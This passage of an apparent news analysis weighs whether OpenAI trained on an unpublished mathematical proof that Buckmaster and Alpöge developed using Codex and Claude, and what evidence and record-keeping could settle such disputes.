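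The later statement is firmer than the first but covers less. It covers the two months before September 9, which include the August 15 breakthrough and the weeks leading up to it. But Simon Willison notes that the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Codex and Claude extensively. The statement doesn't cover prompts from before early July, and it names only Buckmaster, so it doesn't address anything Alpöge entered through a separate account. Both of OpenAI's statements could therefore be true.

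Recent prompts might have had no influence. OpenAI may have stopped adding user data to the model's training sets before July, or Buckmaster may have opted out. OpenAI could document the first by showing the date of the newest user conversation in those sets, and the second by showing the account's settings and when they last changed. It would also need to check the further trained version of the model that it switched to during the run.

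Willison complains that AI companies don't explain what they mean by using customers' data to improve their models. The phrase could cover training on a mathematician's draft, or just counting how often a product fails. Only training on the draft could plausibly give a model the key step of a proof.

Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying OpenAI trained on the unpublished proof. That fairly summarizes the public evidence, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the question. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. An investigator would need the pair's dated drafts and Codex sessions, along with OpenAI's prompts, search logs, staff messages and training-data records. The prompts, which OpenAI has offered to show, would help establish what staff told the agents, but not what the model had learned beforehand.

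Researchers who use these tools for unpublished work can make a later audit easier by keeping copies of their sessions, saving a dated record of their data settings, and sending hashes of their drafts to a timestamping service. The timestamped hashes would prove that a draft existed by a certain date without revealing its contents, but they would not show whether the provider had trained on it.
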